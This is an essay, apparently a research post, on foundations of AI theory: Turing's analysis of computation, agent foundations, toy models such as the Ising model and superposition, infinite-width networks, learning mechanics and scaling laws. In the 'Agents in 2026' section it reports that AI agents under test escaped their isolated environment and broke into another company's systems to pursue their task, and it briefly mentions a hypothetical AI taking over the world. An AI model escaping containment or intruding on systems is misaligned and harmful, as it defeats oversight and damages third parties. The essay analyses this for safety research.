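Altair originally said Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography of Turing that he wanted to solve the Entscheidungsproblem. This problem, popularised by the mathematician David Hilbert, asks for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given formula of basic logic is provable. Altair admitted that he wasn't very confident of his version.

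*On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) had to define a method in order to show that no such method exists. Turing analysed the work of a "computer", which at that time meant a person who calculated by following rules. In the passage that Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint in *Turing and Post on Computability*, he imagines this person working on a strip of paper divided into squares. There are finitely many kinds of symbol, because an unlimited supply would include symbols too similar to tell apart. The person can see only a limited number of squares at once, has a limited number of relevant states of mind, and changes one symbol at a time. Turing justifies the limit on what a person can see by appealing to experience, since nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

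These limits make it possible to write down everything the person might do. Suppose there are ten symbols, counting the blank, and the person sees three squares at a time and has 100 states of mind. That gives 1,000 possible views of the paper and 100,000 combinations of view and state. A table with 100,000 lines can give the next step for each combination, and a machine can follow the table.

A Turing machine, which reads one square at a time, does the same work in smaller steps. One such machine adds 1 to a binary number, starting at the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

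Turing thus outlined a proof that if people calculate in the way he described, a machine of this kind can do any calculation that a person can do by rote. The claim that these machines can do every such calculation is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Turing wrote that all arguments for it must ultimately be appeals to intuition, and so "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He needed the thesis because his theorem showed only that no machine could solve the decision problem, and the thesis extended that result to people who follow rules.

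### Agreement between definitions, and what it left open

Turing offered two other kinds of evidence. He showed that many familiar numbers are computable, including π, e and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He also proved that his definition agreed with Alonzo Church's, which he had learned about while preparing his paper.

Church had proposed two definitions. One used repeated substitution, and the other used recursive functions, which can calculate a value from earlier values (5! is 5 times 4!, for example). Church and Stephen Kleene proved that both define the same functions, and Turing showed that his machines compute those functions too. Emil Post, working independently of Turing, described a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking them and erasing the marks.

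Agreement of this kind is evidence because definitions that reflected their inventors' quirks would probably disagree somewhere. An earlier candidate, the class now called the primitive recursive functions, failed in this way. Wilhelm Ackermann found a function that grows too fast to belong to the class, although anyone can calculate it by rote given enough time. Since 1936 nobody has found a similar counterexample to the Church–Turing thesis.

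Definitions that agree can still share a mistaken assumption, and agreement alone didn't convince Kurt Gödel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), he called Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory and seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis. He later objected to Turing's limit on states of mind because he thought the mind constantly develops. The logician Robin Gandy thought Turing had been too quick to reduce two-dimensional paper to a strip.

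Post regarded the thesis as a working hypothesis that might become a natural law, and he criticised Church for presenting it as a definition, because this hid "the need of its continual verification". Kleene held that nobody could prove the thesis, since the everyday idea of a method is vague. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 2013 that it is provable if one treats a calculation as a deduction from its instructions. His argument relies on Gödel's proof that the rules of basic logic suffice to derive everything that follows logically from premises written in its language. A machine can search through these derivations. But someone who doubts that every calculation is a deduction of this kind can still doubt the thesis.

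Turing's paper is a good precedent for Altair's view that careful thought about familiar facts can produce an exact concept. It is a weaker precedent for studying agents that don't exist, because people had calculated by rote for centuries, and Turing could do it himself and notice what it required. Altair's experience of agents is mostly of humans, and it's unclear how far this carries over to powerful AI systems.

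### Is there a middle position?

In *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* (June 2026), the pseudonymous writer Fernand0 argued that it makes no sense to ask for more "empirical grounding" in agent foundations. Fernand0 reasons that if future textbooks present a self-contained network of concepts and proofs about agency, as they do for computability, the field doesn't need experiments, just as building computers adds nothing to computability theory. Otherwise, the field's question is badly posed, and any experiments should serve whatever better questions replace it. For example, someone in the early 1800s who looked for a single theory of why lapis lazuli and the sky are blue would have been combining unrelated problems.

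The follow-up post, *Bunk in AF*, describes two imaginary people, Alice, who believes in the field, and Bob, who doesn't. They agree that the field contains some rubbish and that experiments could improve part of it. But Alice is thinking of work that never belonged in the field, while Bob is thinking of whatever he can rescue from it, so their agreement is little evidence that the field itself needs experiments.

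Geometry is a useful test of this argument. Euclid's geometry is a self-contained network of concepts and proofs, and no measurement can refute its theorem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But on a sphere, a triangle with one corner at the pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Mathematicians developed consistent geometries of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, but finding out which geometry describes physical space requires observation. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun and found evidence for the curvature that Einstein had predicted.

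Fernand0 allows for this by placing questions about which results to use outside agent foundations proper. On that reading, the argument is correct about finished mathematics but is no longer an objection to people who ask for grounding. They want to know whether a given theory describes the AI systems that developers will build, and several consistent theories of agency could give different answers. Alignment needs the equivalent of physical geometry as well as pure geometry. While the network of proofs is incomplete, as it is now, experiments can also help researchers choose what to define.

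An earlier post by the same writer, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, makes the dichotomy look less sharp. It separates four levels at which people can define computation: what a Turing machine can calculate, how calculations divide into classes by difficulty, what is practical in our universe, and what a physical computer does. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis belongs to the third level. It holds that a problem is practical only if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The thesis is abstract and mathematical in form but depends on facts about the universe, and the same could be true of a theory of agency.

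A reader objected that agent foundations must describe present-day examples to solve alignment. Fernand0 replied that researchers might come to understand some powerful but structurally simple agents first, just as chemists can make simple materials without being able to characterise every compound. This is possible, but understanding those agents helps only if developers can and do build them.

### Agents in 2026

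In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that would help with their task. Dmitry Vaintrob, who wrote *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, said he was surprised that their behaviour was both goal-directed and short-sighted. He had imagined that early warning signs would come either from a long-term plotter, which might take over the world to finish its task, or from a system pursuing a stand-in for its trained goal, as a creature that evolved to reproduce might simply try to eat as much as possible. Instead, the agents seemed to him to be pursuing the goal they had been given, but over a short period, and he compared this to an addict seeking a dose. He cautioned that it is risky to imagine being a model.

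This weakens Altair's claim that existing models don't display the phenomenon, because a system that works around obstacles to reach a goal has at least part of what a theory of agents should explain. Altair could still argue that much more capable agents may behave differently, and the incident isn't evidence against that.

The mathematics of agents could already describe short-sighted behaviour. In a standard model, an agent multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003 per cent of its full value, and with γ = 0.999 it counts for about 90 per cent. Both agents are goal-directed, but only the first is short-sighted. The model doesn't determine which value of γ training will produce, but researchers can investigate that by offering a system a choice between a small gain now and a larger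 one later. One person's surprise is limited evidence, however. A reader of Vaintrob's note recalled an earlier remark by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had expected advanced systems to crave reward.

Altair's warning about danger has held up better than his claim about present models. The agents broke into another company's systems even though they were in a test. Researchers now have more agent behaviour to study than in August 2025, and stronger reasons to run such tests on weaker systems and under tighter containment.

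## Toy models and why they sometimes transfer

Tests on weaker AI systems are safer, but even a small language model is too complicated for anyone to understand completely. Physicists often start with a toy model, a simplified system that keeps the mechanism under study and is small enough to solve or simulate fully.

The builder of a toy model chooses every ingredient and can trace each result to its cause. A small language model trained on ordinary text, by contrast, is a miniature of the real thing, and researchers still have to find out what happens inside it. Measurement can refute a toy model once its builder says which real system it should resemble, and in which respects. Metaphors and definitions can't be tested this way. A metaphor, such as picturing training as a ball rolling downhill, gives no numbers that could be wrong, and a definition fixes what a word means.

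### What the Ising model drops and keeps

Iron stops being a permanent magnet above about 770 °C, its Curie temperature. The Ising model shows how heat can destroy magnetism abruptly. The model is a grid of magnets that each point up or down. Two neighbours have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree, and an arrangement with total energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/kT).

The Ising model of a magnet leaves out the electrons, the quantum mechanics that makes neighbouring spins align, the vibrations of the crystal, and every spin direction except up and down. It keeps the competition between alignment, which lowers the energy, and heat, which favours disorder because there are far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones.

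Ernst Ising solved the model for a single row of magnets in the 1920s and found no magnetism at any temperature above zero. Reversing every magnet beyond some point in the row creates only one pair of neighbors pointing in opposite directions, which raises the energy by 2J however long the row is. A long row has so many places for such a break that heat always produces some. Ising wrongly concluded that the model would fail in three dimensions too.

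In a square grid, reversing a patch of magnets takes 2J of energy for every step of its boundary. A boundary of L steps has at most about 3ᴸ shapes, since each step can go straight, left or right. The combined weight of all these boundaries is at most about (3·exp(−2J/kT))ᴸ, which shrinks as L grows if kT is below 2J/ln 3, or 1.8J. Large reversed patches are then rare, and most of the magnets stay aligned. Lars Onsager's exact solution, published in 1944, gives a critical temperature of kT = 2.27J, so the mechanism in this rough argument is correct and its temperature estimate is approximately right.

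### Universality

Just below the critical temperature T꜀, the magnetisation of the three-dimensional Ising model is proportional to (T꜀ − T) raised to the power of about 0.326. Below its own critical temperature, a fluid can exist as liquid and vapour side by side, and the difference between their densities vanishes with the same exponent. Getting eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the magnetisation in the model and the density difference in the fluid. The Ising model does not predict a fluid's critical temperature, which is 374 °C for water and 31 °C for carbon dioxide.

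Within the model too, changing the grid from square to triangular raises the critical temperature from 2.27J/k to 3.64J/k but leaves the exponent at exactly 1/8. Near the critical temperature, patches of aligned magnets grow much larger than the distance between neighbours. The behaviour of patches this large depends on only a few things, such as the number of dimensions, the range of the forces and the number of directions in which the magnets can point. Most other details change the critical temperature but not the exponent. This is called universality, and experiments support it well, although physicists have no general proof.

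A crude model can therefore be exactly right about one quantity and useless for another. It must still keep the few details that matter, such as the ability of iron's atomic magnets to point in any direction. Models with that property have an exponent of about 0.37. Ziming Liu (2026), in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, remarks that the simplest Ising model can even predict the Curie temperatures of some materials. That prediction requires a value of J for each material, which universality does not determine.

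### Storing two features in one number

Neural networks often contain neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which makes the networks hard to interpret one neuron at a time. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in German, and the dimensions are the numbers the network can use to record such properties.

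*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tests whether this can happen in a small network. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, and then computes a reconstruction x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The loss is the average squared difference between x′ and x, with more important features counting for more.

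The simplest case has two equally important features and one hidden number. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. An active feature has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an inactive one has the value 0.

One arrangement stores the features with opposite signs, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is active, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network recovers 0.3 and 0. Both answers are too low by 0.5, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the total squared error averages 1/3 when both features are active. Both are active with probability p², so the average over all inputs is p²/3.

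The other arrangement stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. The best constant guess for the dropped feature is its average, p/2, and the loss is then its variance. The average of x₂² is p/3, so the loss is p/3 − p²/4.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Cost of opposite signs, p²/3 | Cost of dropping one, p/3 − p²/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.078 |
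| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.098 |

The losses are equal when p/3 = 7p²/12, which gives p = 4/7. Below that, opposite signs are better, and above it, dropping a feature is better. As features become rare, the loss from sharing falls as p², because sharing causes errors only when both features are active, while the loss from dropping a feature falls only as p, because it causes errors whenever that feature is active. As p approaches 1, the two features are almost always active together, and a feature that is nearly always active is easier to guess.

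If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, with I at most 1, the same calculation gives a flip at p = 4I/(2 + 5I). When I = 0.1, the second feature is worth storing this way only if the features are active less than 16 per cent of the time.

Without ReLU, sharing a dimension would never be worthwhile. Whenever the first feature was active, the network would output a negative value for the second, which would be an error. ReLU changes that value to zero, which is correct.

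### How exact is the flip?

The value 4/7 is exact for a choice between these two arrangements, but a trained network can use any weights. At p = 4/7, increasing the size of both opposite-sign weights from 1 to about 1.06 lowers the loss by about 3 per cent.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the constants b, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He found that as sparsity changes, the best weights move smoothly in some places and appear to jump in others. He also found an arrangement that the paper had overlooked, in which both weights are about 0.71 and have the same sign. The network then outputs the average of the two features for each one. The resulting loss is half the average of (x₁ − x₂)², or p/3 − p²/4, the same as the loss from dropping a feature and guessing its average.

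Elhage and colleagues also trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. The map of solutions resembled the one they had calculated from fixed arrangements, including an abrupt change between strategies. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiments and found that the map looked quite different with other functions in place of ReLU. Where the change occurs depends on such details, just as the Ising model's critical temperature depends on the grid.

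With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes might be peculiar to the toy model. They thought real networks were more likely to have superposition itself, and a mixture of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several.

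*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. A narrow network represented some features and ignored others, although all the features were statistically identical. As the network widened, the share of represented features rose smoothly to 100 per cent. The width needed to represent them all grows roughly as E·ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active. Here that gives about 265, up to a constant factor.

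For feature values between 0 and 1, the formula that Guo and colleagues derive for the loss from an ignored feature reduces to p/3 − p²/4. The loss from a represented feature again grows roughly as p², and it shrinks as the network widens. The trade-off between p and p² therefore remains in a network thousands of times larger, but the jump at 4/7 becomes a smooth transition.

### From the toy to language models

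The calculation suggests where to look for superposition in a real network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as the natural candidates, and notes that features that are frequent or matter for safety may need cleaner directions. However, training loss doesn't account for which features matter for safety. A feature that marks an unusual kind of deception might be active only once in a million words, which would make it an ideal candidate for superposition and hard for an inspector to isolate.

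If a network stores sparse features as overlapping directions, it should be possible to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the paper version of work on Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first released in 2024, credits the toy model with triggering this line of research. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) also presents this history as a case of theory leading to a tool, but notes that the toy model assumes features are directions and that its builders designed it to encourage superposition.

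Researchers have since found millions of directions in language models that are easier to interpret than single neurons, and adjusting some of them changes a model's behaviour. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, calls superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact". A neuron can respond to several unrelated features even when the network has enough neurons for all its features, and sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. There is also substantial evidence that some features aren't single directions. For example, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

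*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) is the most quantitative test. It uses the toy model to explain why larger language models have lower loss. When a network of width m represents far more than m features, their directions must overlap, and the average squared overlap is about 1/m. The loss from this interference should also fall as 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it.

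In the toy model this held for many patterns of feature frequency. When the frequency of the r-th most common feature was proportional to 1/rᵅ, the exponent stayed close to 1 until α reached about 1.5. The frequencies of word fragments in real text follow this pattern with α close to 1. The superposition work comes closest to universality here, because many details change the size of the loss but not the exponent.

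The researchers then examined four families of openly available language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a feature. Overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

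This is a good result for a model without any of the layers in which a language model does most of its processing, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism. Directions chosen at random in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and Liu and colleagues mention a different toy model that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m for other reasons. They also don't explain why language models represent all their word fragments, when the toy networks often did so only after the researchers changed the training rule to encourage it.

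*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compares the toy model with a small language model that Anthropic had studied earlier. When features share directions, accidental connections form between unrelated features. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, these resembled the strange connections in the language model. In both cases, two networks trained from different random starting points had similar strong connections, but the rest differed.

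But the resemblance was closer when Olah and colleagues stopped training the toy network early. Accidental connections in the language model were sometimes as strong as the real ones, and the simple toy model didn't reproduce this. They built a more complex version that did, but reported that suitable settings were tricky to find, and they call the work very preliminary. Adjusting a toy model until it looks right shows that an explanation is possible, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

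### Studying what is tractable

Many people suspect that researchers study toy models because they can solve them, and that the problems that matter lie elsewhere. The toy model of superposition partly supports this suspicion. Its features are independent and known in advance, and its task is to copy its input. In a language model, the features depend on one another, nobody has a list of the true ones, and the model does much more than copy. According to the survey, the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms helps make it safer is also largely untested.

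The physicist Ziming Liu, who also worked on the study of language-model loss, raises a version of the objection. What works in a toy model may not work in a real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons. He treats a model as a network plus data, each of which can be simple or complex, and counts every combination except a complex network on complex data as a toy model. To connect a toy model to a real one, he recommends building a series of models between them, changing one thing at a time. If the models at the two ends behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and finding that step shows which ingredient matters.

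Liu gives an example from a project he supervised on image generators. A student tried to reproduce a puzzling behaviour with a small network and two-dimensional data. The behaviour appeared, but nobody could tell whether it had the same cause. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and cutting the data to ten images, one for each category.

A path like this makes it harder to mistake a resemblance for an explanation. The objection still stands, because researchers choose the path and are likely to choose steps they can manage. Liu himself describes the incentives in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025). Journals and conferences reward better performance or a striking story, and researchers tend to leave a toy model as soon as it gives the result they wanted. He would rather they kept playing with it until they understood it thoroughly.

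It is still reasonable to start with a model because it is tractable. Ising's tractable row of magnets gave the wrong answer about iron, but later physicists learned from it that the number of dimensions matters. The mistake was to draw a conclusion about three dimensions before anyone had examined how the model changes from one dimension to two.

### When a toy model is evidence

A toy model's result is more trustworthy if it still holds when we change the details in which the model differs from the real system. In the work so far, the competition between p and p² has held under such changes, but the value 4/7 has not.

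The toy model should also predict something its builder didn't use to construct it, and that rival explanations don't predict. The exponent near 1 for language models meets the first condition better than the second. A stronger test would change the supposed cause inside a real network. For instance, researchers could train otherwise identical language models under rules that encourage or discourage superposition, then check whether the loss changes with width as the toy model predicts.

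Finally, someone has to check that the large system meets the toy model's assumptions. The two-feature calculation assumes the features are independent. If they were always active together, opposite signs would give a loss of p/3, and dropping one feature would be better at every value of p. If they were never active together, opposite signs would give no loss. Features in language models probably lie between these extremes, but measuring how often two features occur together requires knowing what the features are. Researchers currently rely on tools such as sparse autoencoders to identify features, and those tools share many of the toy model's assumptions.

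## Effective theories and controlled approximations

Someone can solve a toy model exactly and still not know how far its answers are from the real system's. Physicists deal with this problem by looking for an effective theory, a description that uses a few large-scale variables, leaves out finer detail, and is accurate within a stated range. The gas law PV = NkT, which leaves out individual molecules, is an effective theory. It is also a controlled approximation, meaning that its error shrinks in a known way as a stated quantity changes, in this case as the density falls. A theory's regime of validity is the range of conditions in which its predictions hold, which for the gas law includes thin gases and excludes liquids.

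A fit is a curve chosen because it passes close to the data. It may be very accurate there, but it gives no reason to expect any particular error elsewhere. A theorem gives a guarantee, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Coin flips are a simple way to compare fits, theorems and controlled approximations.

### A hundred coin flips

If we toss a fair coin N times, count heads as +1 and tails as −1, and divide the total by √N, the result S is usually between −2 and 2 however large N is. As N grows, the distribution of S approaches the Gaussian, or bell curve, whose height at x is proportional to exp(−x²/2). For N = 100, this curve lets us approximate the distribution of S without listing all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

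One measure of the error is the excess kurtosis, which is the average of S⁴ minus its Gaussian value of 3. Expanding the fourth power of the sum gives products of four steps, and a product averages zero unless every step in it appears an even number of times. That leaves N products where one step appears four times and 3N(N − 1) where two steps appear twice each. Each of these averages 1, so the average of S⁴ is [N + 3N(N − 1)]/N², or 3 − 2/N. The excess kurtosis is therefore −2/N, which is −0.02 for 100 flips and halves whenever N doubles.

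The Gaussian also approximates other averages well. For 100 flips, the average distance of S from zero is 0.796, and the Gaussian gives 0.798. The chance that S falls outside ±1.9 is 5.69 per cent, and the Gaussian gives 5.74.

But S can reach ±10 only if all 100 flips agree, which has a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. The Gaussian gives 1.5 × 10⁻²³ for a result at least that extreme, which is about ten million times too high. The true probability falls roughly as exp(−x²/2 − x⁴/12N), with further terms that matter only when x is very large. The x⁴ term, which the Gaussian omits, lowers the probability by about 1 per cent at x = 2 and by a factor of 1.7 at x = 5. The Gaussian is therefore reliable while x is well below the fourth root of 12N, which is about 6 for 100 flips. With 10,000 flips this limit rises to about 19, but the largest possible value of S rises to 100. Adding flips improves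 the approximation at any fixed x but never makes it accurate at the extremes.

A person who simulated 10,000 such sums and fitted a curve to them would probably see nothing beyond ±5, and would have no basis for predicting what happens with 400 flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem, guarantees for every N and every x that the chance of S reaching ±x or beyond is at most 2·exp(−x²/2). For x = 1.9 this gives 33 per cent, almost six times the true value, but the bound is never too low. The inequality is therefore the better choice when a risk must not be underestimated, while the Gaussian better describes what usually happens.

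### Networks of infinite width

A similar calculation applies to a neural network before training, when its weights are random. The output of a network with one hidden layer of N neurons is a sum of N independent contributions, so it becomes Gaussian as the width N goes to infinity. Radford Neal described this limit in 1996, and others later extended it to networks with many layers.

Roberts explains that the infinite-width limit is attractive because a network with infinitely many parameters has a very short description. A general description of how a network's outputs on 100 inputs depend on one another could need about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. In the limit, the description needs only the 5,050 distinct entries in a table of how strongly each pair of outputs varies together.

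The error of this approximation depends on depth as well as width. In a ReLU network with one input, L hidden layers of N neurons each, and random Gaussian weights, each hidden layer multiplies the variance of the output by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. These factors compound, so the excess kurtosis of the output is 3(1 + 5/N)ᴸ − 3, which is close to 15L/N when L/N is small.

| Width N | Hidden layers L | Estimate 15L/N | Exact excess kurtosis |
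|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 50 | 7.5 | 31.4 |

The outputs of a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons are about as close to Gaussian as those of a network with one layer of 100. The excess is positive for these networks, so extreme outputs are more common than the Gaussian predicts, whereas for coin flips they were rarer.

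Roberts, Yaida and Hanin found the same dependence on L/N in a much more general theory. They started from the infinite-width network and added corrections in powers of 1/N, a method physicists call perturbation theory. The leading correction introduces interactions among groups of four neurons. It grows in proportion to depth, so L/N controls the approximation. The more accurate theory is also much more complicated, because the number of values needed to describe this correction grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of inputs, reaching about 10⁸ for 100 inputs.

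Their theory also guides the choice of starting weights. If each layer shrank its signal by 10 per cent, only about 0.5 per cent would remain after 50 layers, and if each enlarged it by 10 per cent, the signal would grow more than a hundredfold. The starting weights should fall between these two cases. Even then, differences between random networks grow with L/N, the ratio of depth to width, which is a reason to keep networks much wider than they are deep. Roberts concludes that the ratio should be small but not zero, because the theory loses something essential at zero.

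### What the limit loses

The infinite-width limit leaves out the learning of features. In the usual set-up, the network adds up the contributions of N neurons and divides the total by √N. Training can then change the output substantially while moving every neuron's weights by only about 1/√N, because N small changes in the same direction add up. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 1 per cent of its size. In the limit, the hidden neurons respond to the data exactly as they did before training, and only the way the network combines their responses changes. This makes the mathematics tractable, but Simon and colleagues report that such theories often predict that a network needs more data than it really does.

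Feature learning returns in a different limit, where the total is divided by N instead of √N and the weights have to move by an amount comparable to their own size. Researchers call these networks "rich" and the others "lazy". Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons it was imitating. When they multiplied its output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved.

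Infinite width therefore doesn't define a single theory, and a theorist has to know which limit a real network resembles. Even the lazy limit may be useful, since there is evidence that fine-tuning changes a language model in a nearly linear way.

Many theorists believe that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer approximates a smooth flow of air on a grid of points. Simon and colleagues call this belief the "Discretization Hypothesis". Nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a benefit of finite size that people can't get any other way.

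### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and 13 co-authors argued that work of this kind is becoming a science, which they call learning mechanics. They offer five lines of evidence, and the results vary a lot in precision.

Some simplified networks are exactly solvable. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear function such as ReLU, so its output is a linear function of its input, although training is still complicated. Suppose a single input passes through two weights, a and b, that start equal, and the correct product is s. For very small training steps, the product p = ab obeys dp/dt = 2p(s − p). Starting from p = 0.001, it reaches half its target at time 1.3 if s = 3, and at time 3.5 if s = 1. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. The solution is exact under the assumptions that Andrew Saxe and colleagues set out in 2014, and experiments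 with linear networks follow the calculated curves. For ordinary networks, there is evidence only that they also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones.

Limits provide another line of evidence. For example, infinite-width theory led researchers to expect lazy and rich behaviour, and both appear in the 200-neuron network. The agreement is qualitative, with no estimate of the error.

The most precise prediction concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. If the loss is ½sw², where s is the sharpness, a training step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1, w oscillates with shrinking swings when s = 19, because the factor is −0.9, and with growing swings when s = 21, because the factor is −1.1. The boundary is s = 2/η, or 20. When researchers trained three kinds of network on small photographs, using all the data at every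 step, the sharpness rose during training and then stayed at or just above 2/η for every step size they tried. The prediction has no adjustable constants. Theorists can also explain why training stays near the boundary without diverging, since the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. They don't have a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

Theory has also helped developers choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as the step size. The best step size normally falls as a network gets wider. A rule called the maximal update parameterisation, which comes from the analysis of the rich limit, rescales the settings so that their best values stay almost the same across widths. Developers can then find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one. Tests on language models of different widths confirm this,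 but Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully account for how well the rule works, because the theory assumes infinitely wide networks and real ones are far narrower.

Finally, different systems often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Claims that different networks also have similar internal representations are harder to assess, because the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

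Simon and colleagues mostly show agreement in graphs and seldom give a numerical error. Of these five results, only the sharpness boundary is a number that one could calculate in advance and compare with a measurement on an ordinary network. That is a thin record for a science of quantitative prediction, though the solved cases and the hyperparameter rule do more than describe past data.

### Scaling laws

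In deep learning, scaling laws relate a model's test loss to its number of parameters and to the amount of data and computation used in training. Each relation is approximately a power law. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured an exponent of about −0.076 for the number of parameters, so a language model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16 per cent lower.

These laws are fits, and an early one shows how a fit can go wrong. Kaplan's measurements implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann concluded that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on less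 than a quarter as much data. Hoffmann's team thought part of the disagreement came from how the earlier experiments had lowered the step size during training. Kaplan's curves had matched those experiments well, but no theory had indicated that the curves depended on this choice.

Superposition is one of several proposed explanations for these power laws. Others include the dimension of the data and power laws in the tasks themselves. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic settings, and they regard such a prediction as a decisive test.

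### Requirements and objections

Simon and colleagues list seven requirements for a mature theory. It should be:

- fundamental, with every assumption eventually derived from the rules of training
- mathematical, with unambiguous quantitative claims
- predictive, with simple experiments that people can repeat
- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights together
- intuitive, preferring simple insight to technical difficulty
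- useful, including as a rigorous foundation for AI safety
- humble, meaning explicit about where it fails.

The last two are in tension. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. That is reasonable for choosing a step size, but it is a more serious concession in safety work, where an attacker can handcraft the input. They make the same choice when they prefer average-case predictions to bounds, which is like using the Gaussian for coin flips instead of Hoeffding's inequality. They do so because neural networks perform much better than the classical bounds can guarantee.

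Simon and colleagues also reply to several objections. One is that researchers have looked for a theory for decades. They answer that large networks are recent and easy to measure, that more people from more fields now work on them, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another objection is that theorists only understand objects far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory will take a long time, but note that theories of small parts already help, as with hyperparameters and some newer training methods. To those who want a theory of data instead, they reply that both are necessary.

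Another objection is that microscopic theories can't capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues answer that people can study networks at three levels, with learning mechanics as the physics, research on a network's internal mechanisms as the biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals as the psychology. This division is sensible, but it puts learning mechanics furthest from what alignment researchers most want to know. Learning mechanics would mostly contribute to alignment indirectly, for instance by showing when a network's features really are single directions.

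The last objection is that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that progress will probably come from people and AI working together for some time, and that human oversight is easier with a theory humans can read. The second reply is a forecast, and the third would hold even if AI systems did most of the work.

### Renormalisation

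Renormalisation is a family of methods for discarding fine detail step by step, while adjusting what remains so that the large-scale predictions stay the same. Ising's row of magnets is one of the few cases where this is easy to do exactly. The strength of the interaction between neighbours, relative to the thermal energy kT, is K = J/kT. Summing the probabilities over both directions of every second magnet removes those magnets from the description. The remaining magnets again form a row in which each interacts only with its neighbours, now with strength K′ = ½·ln cosh(2K).

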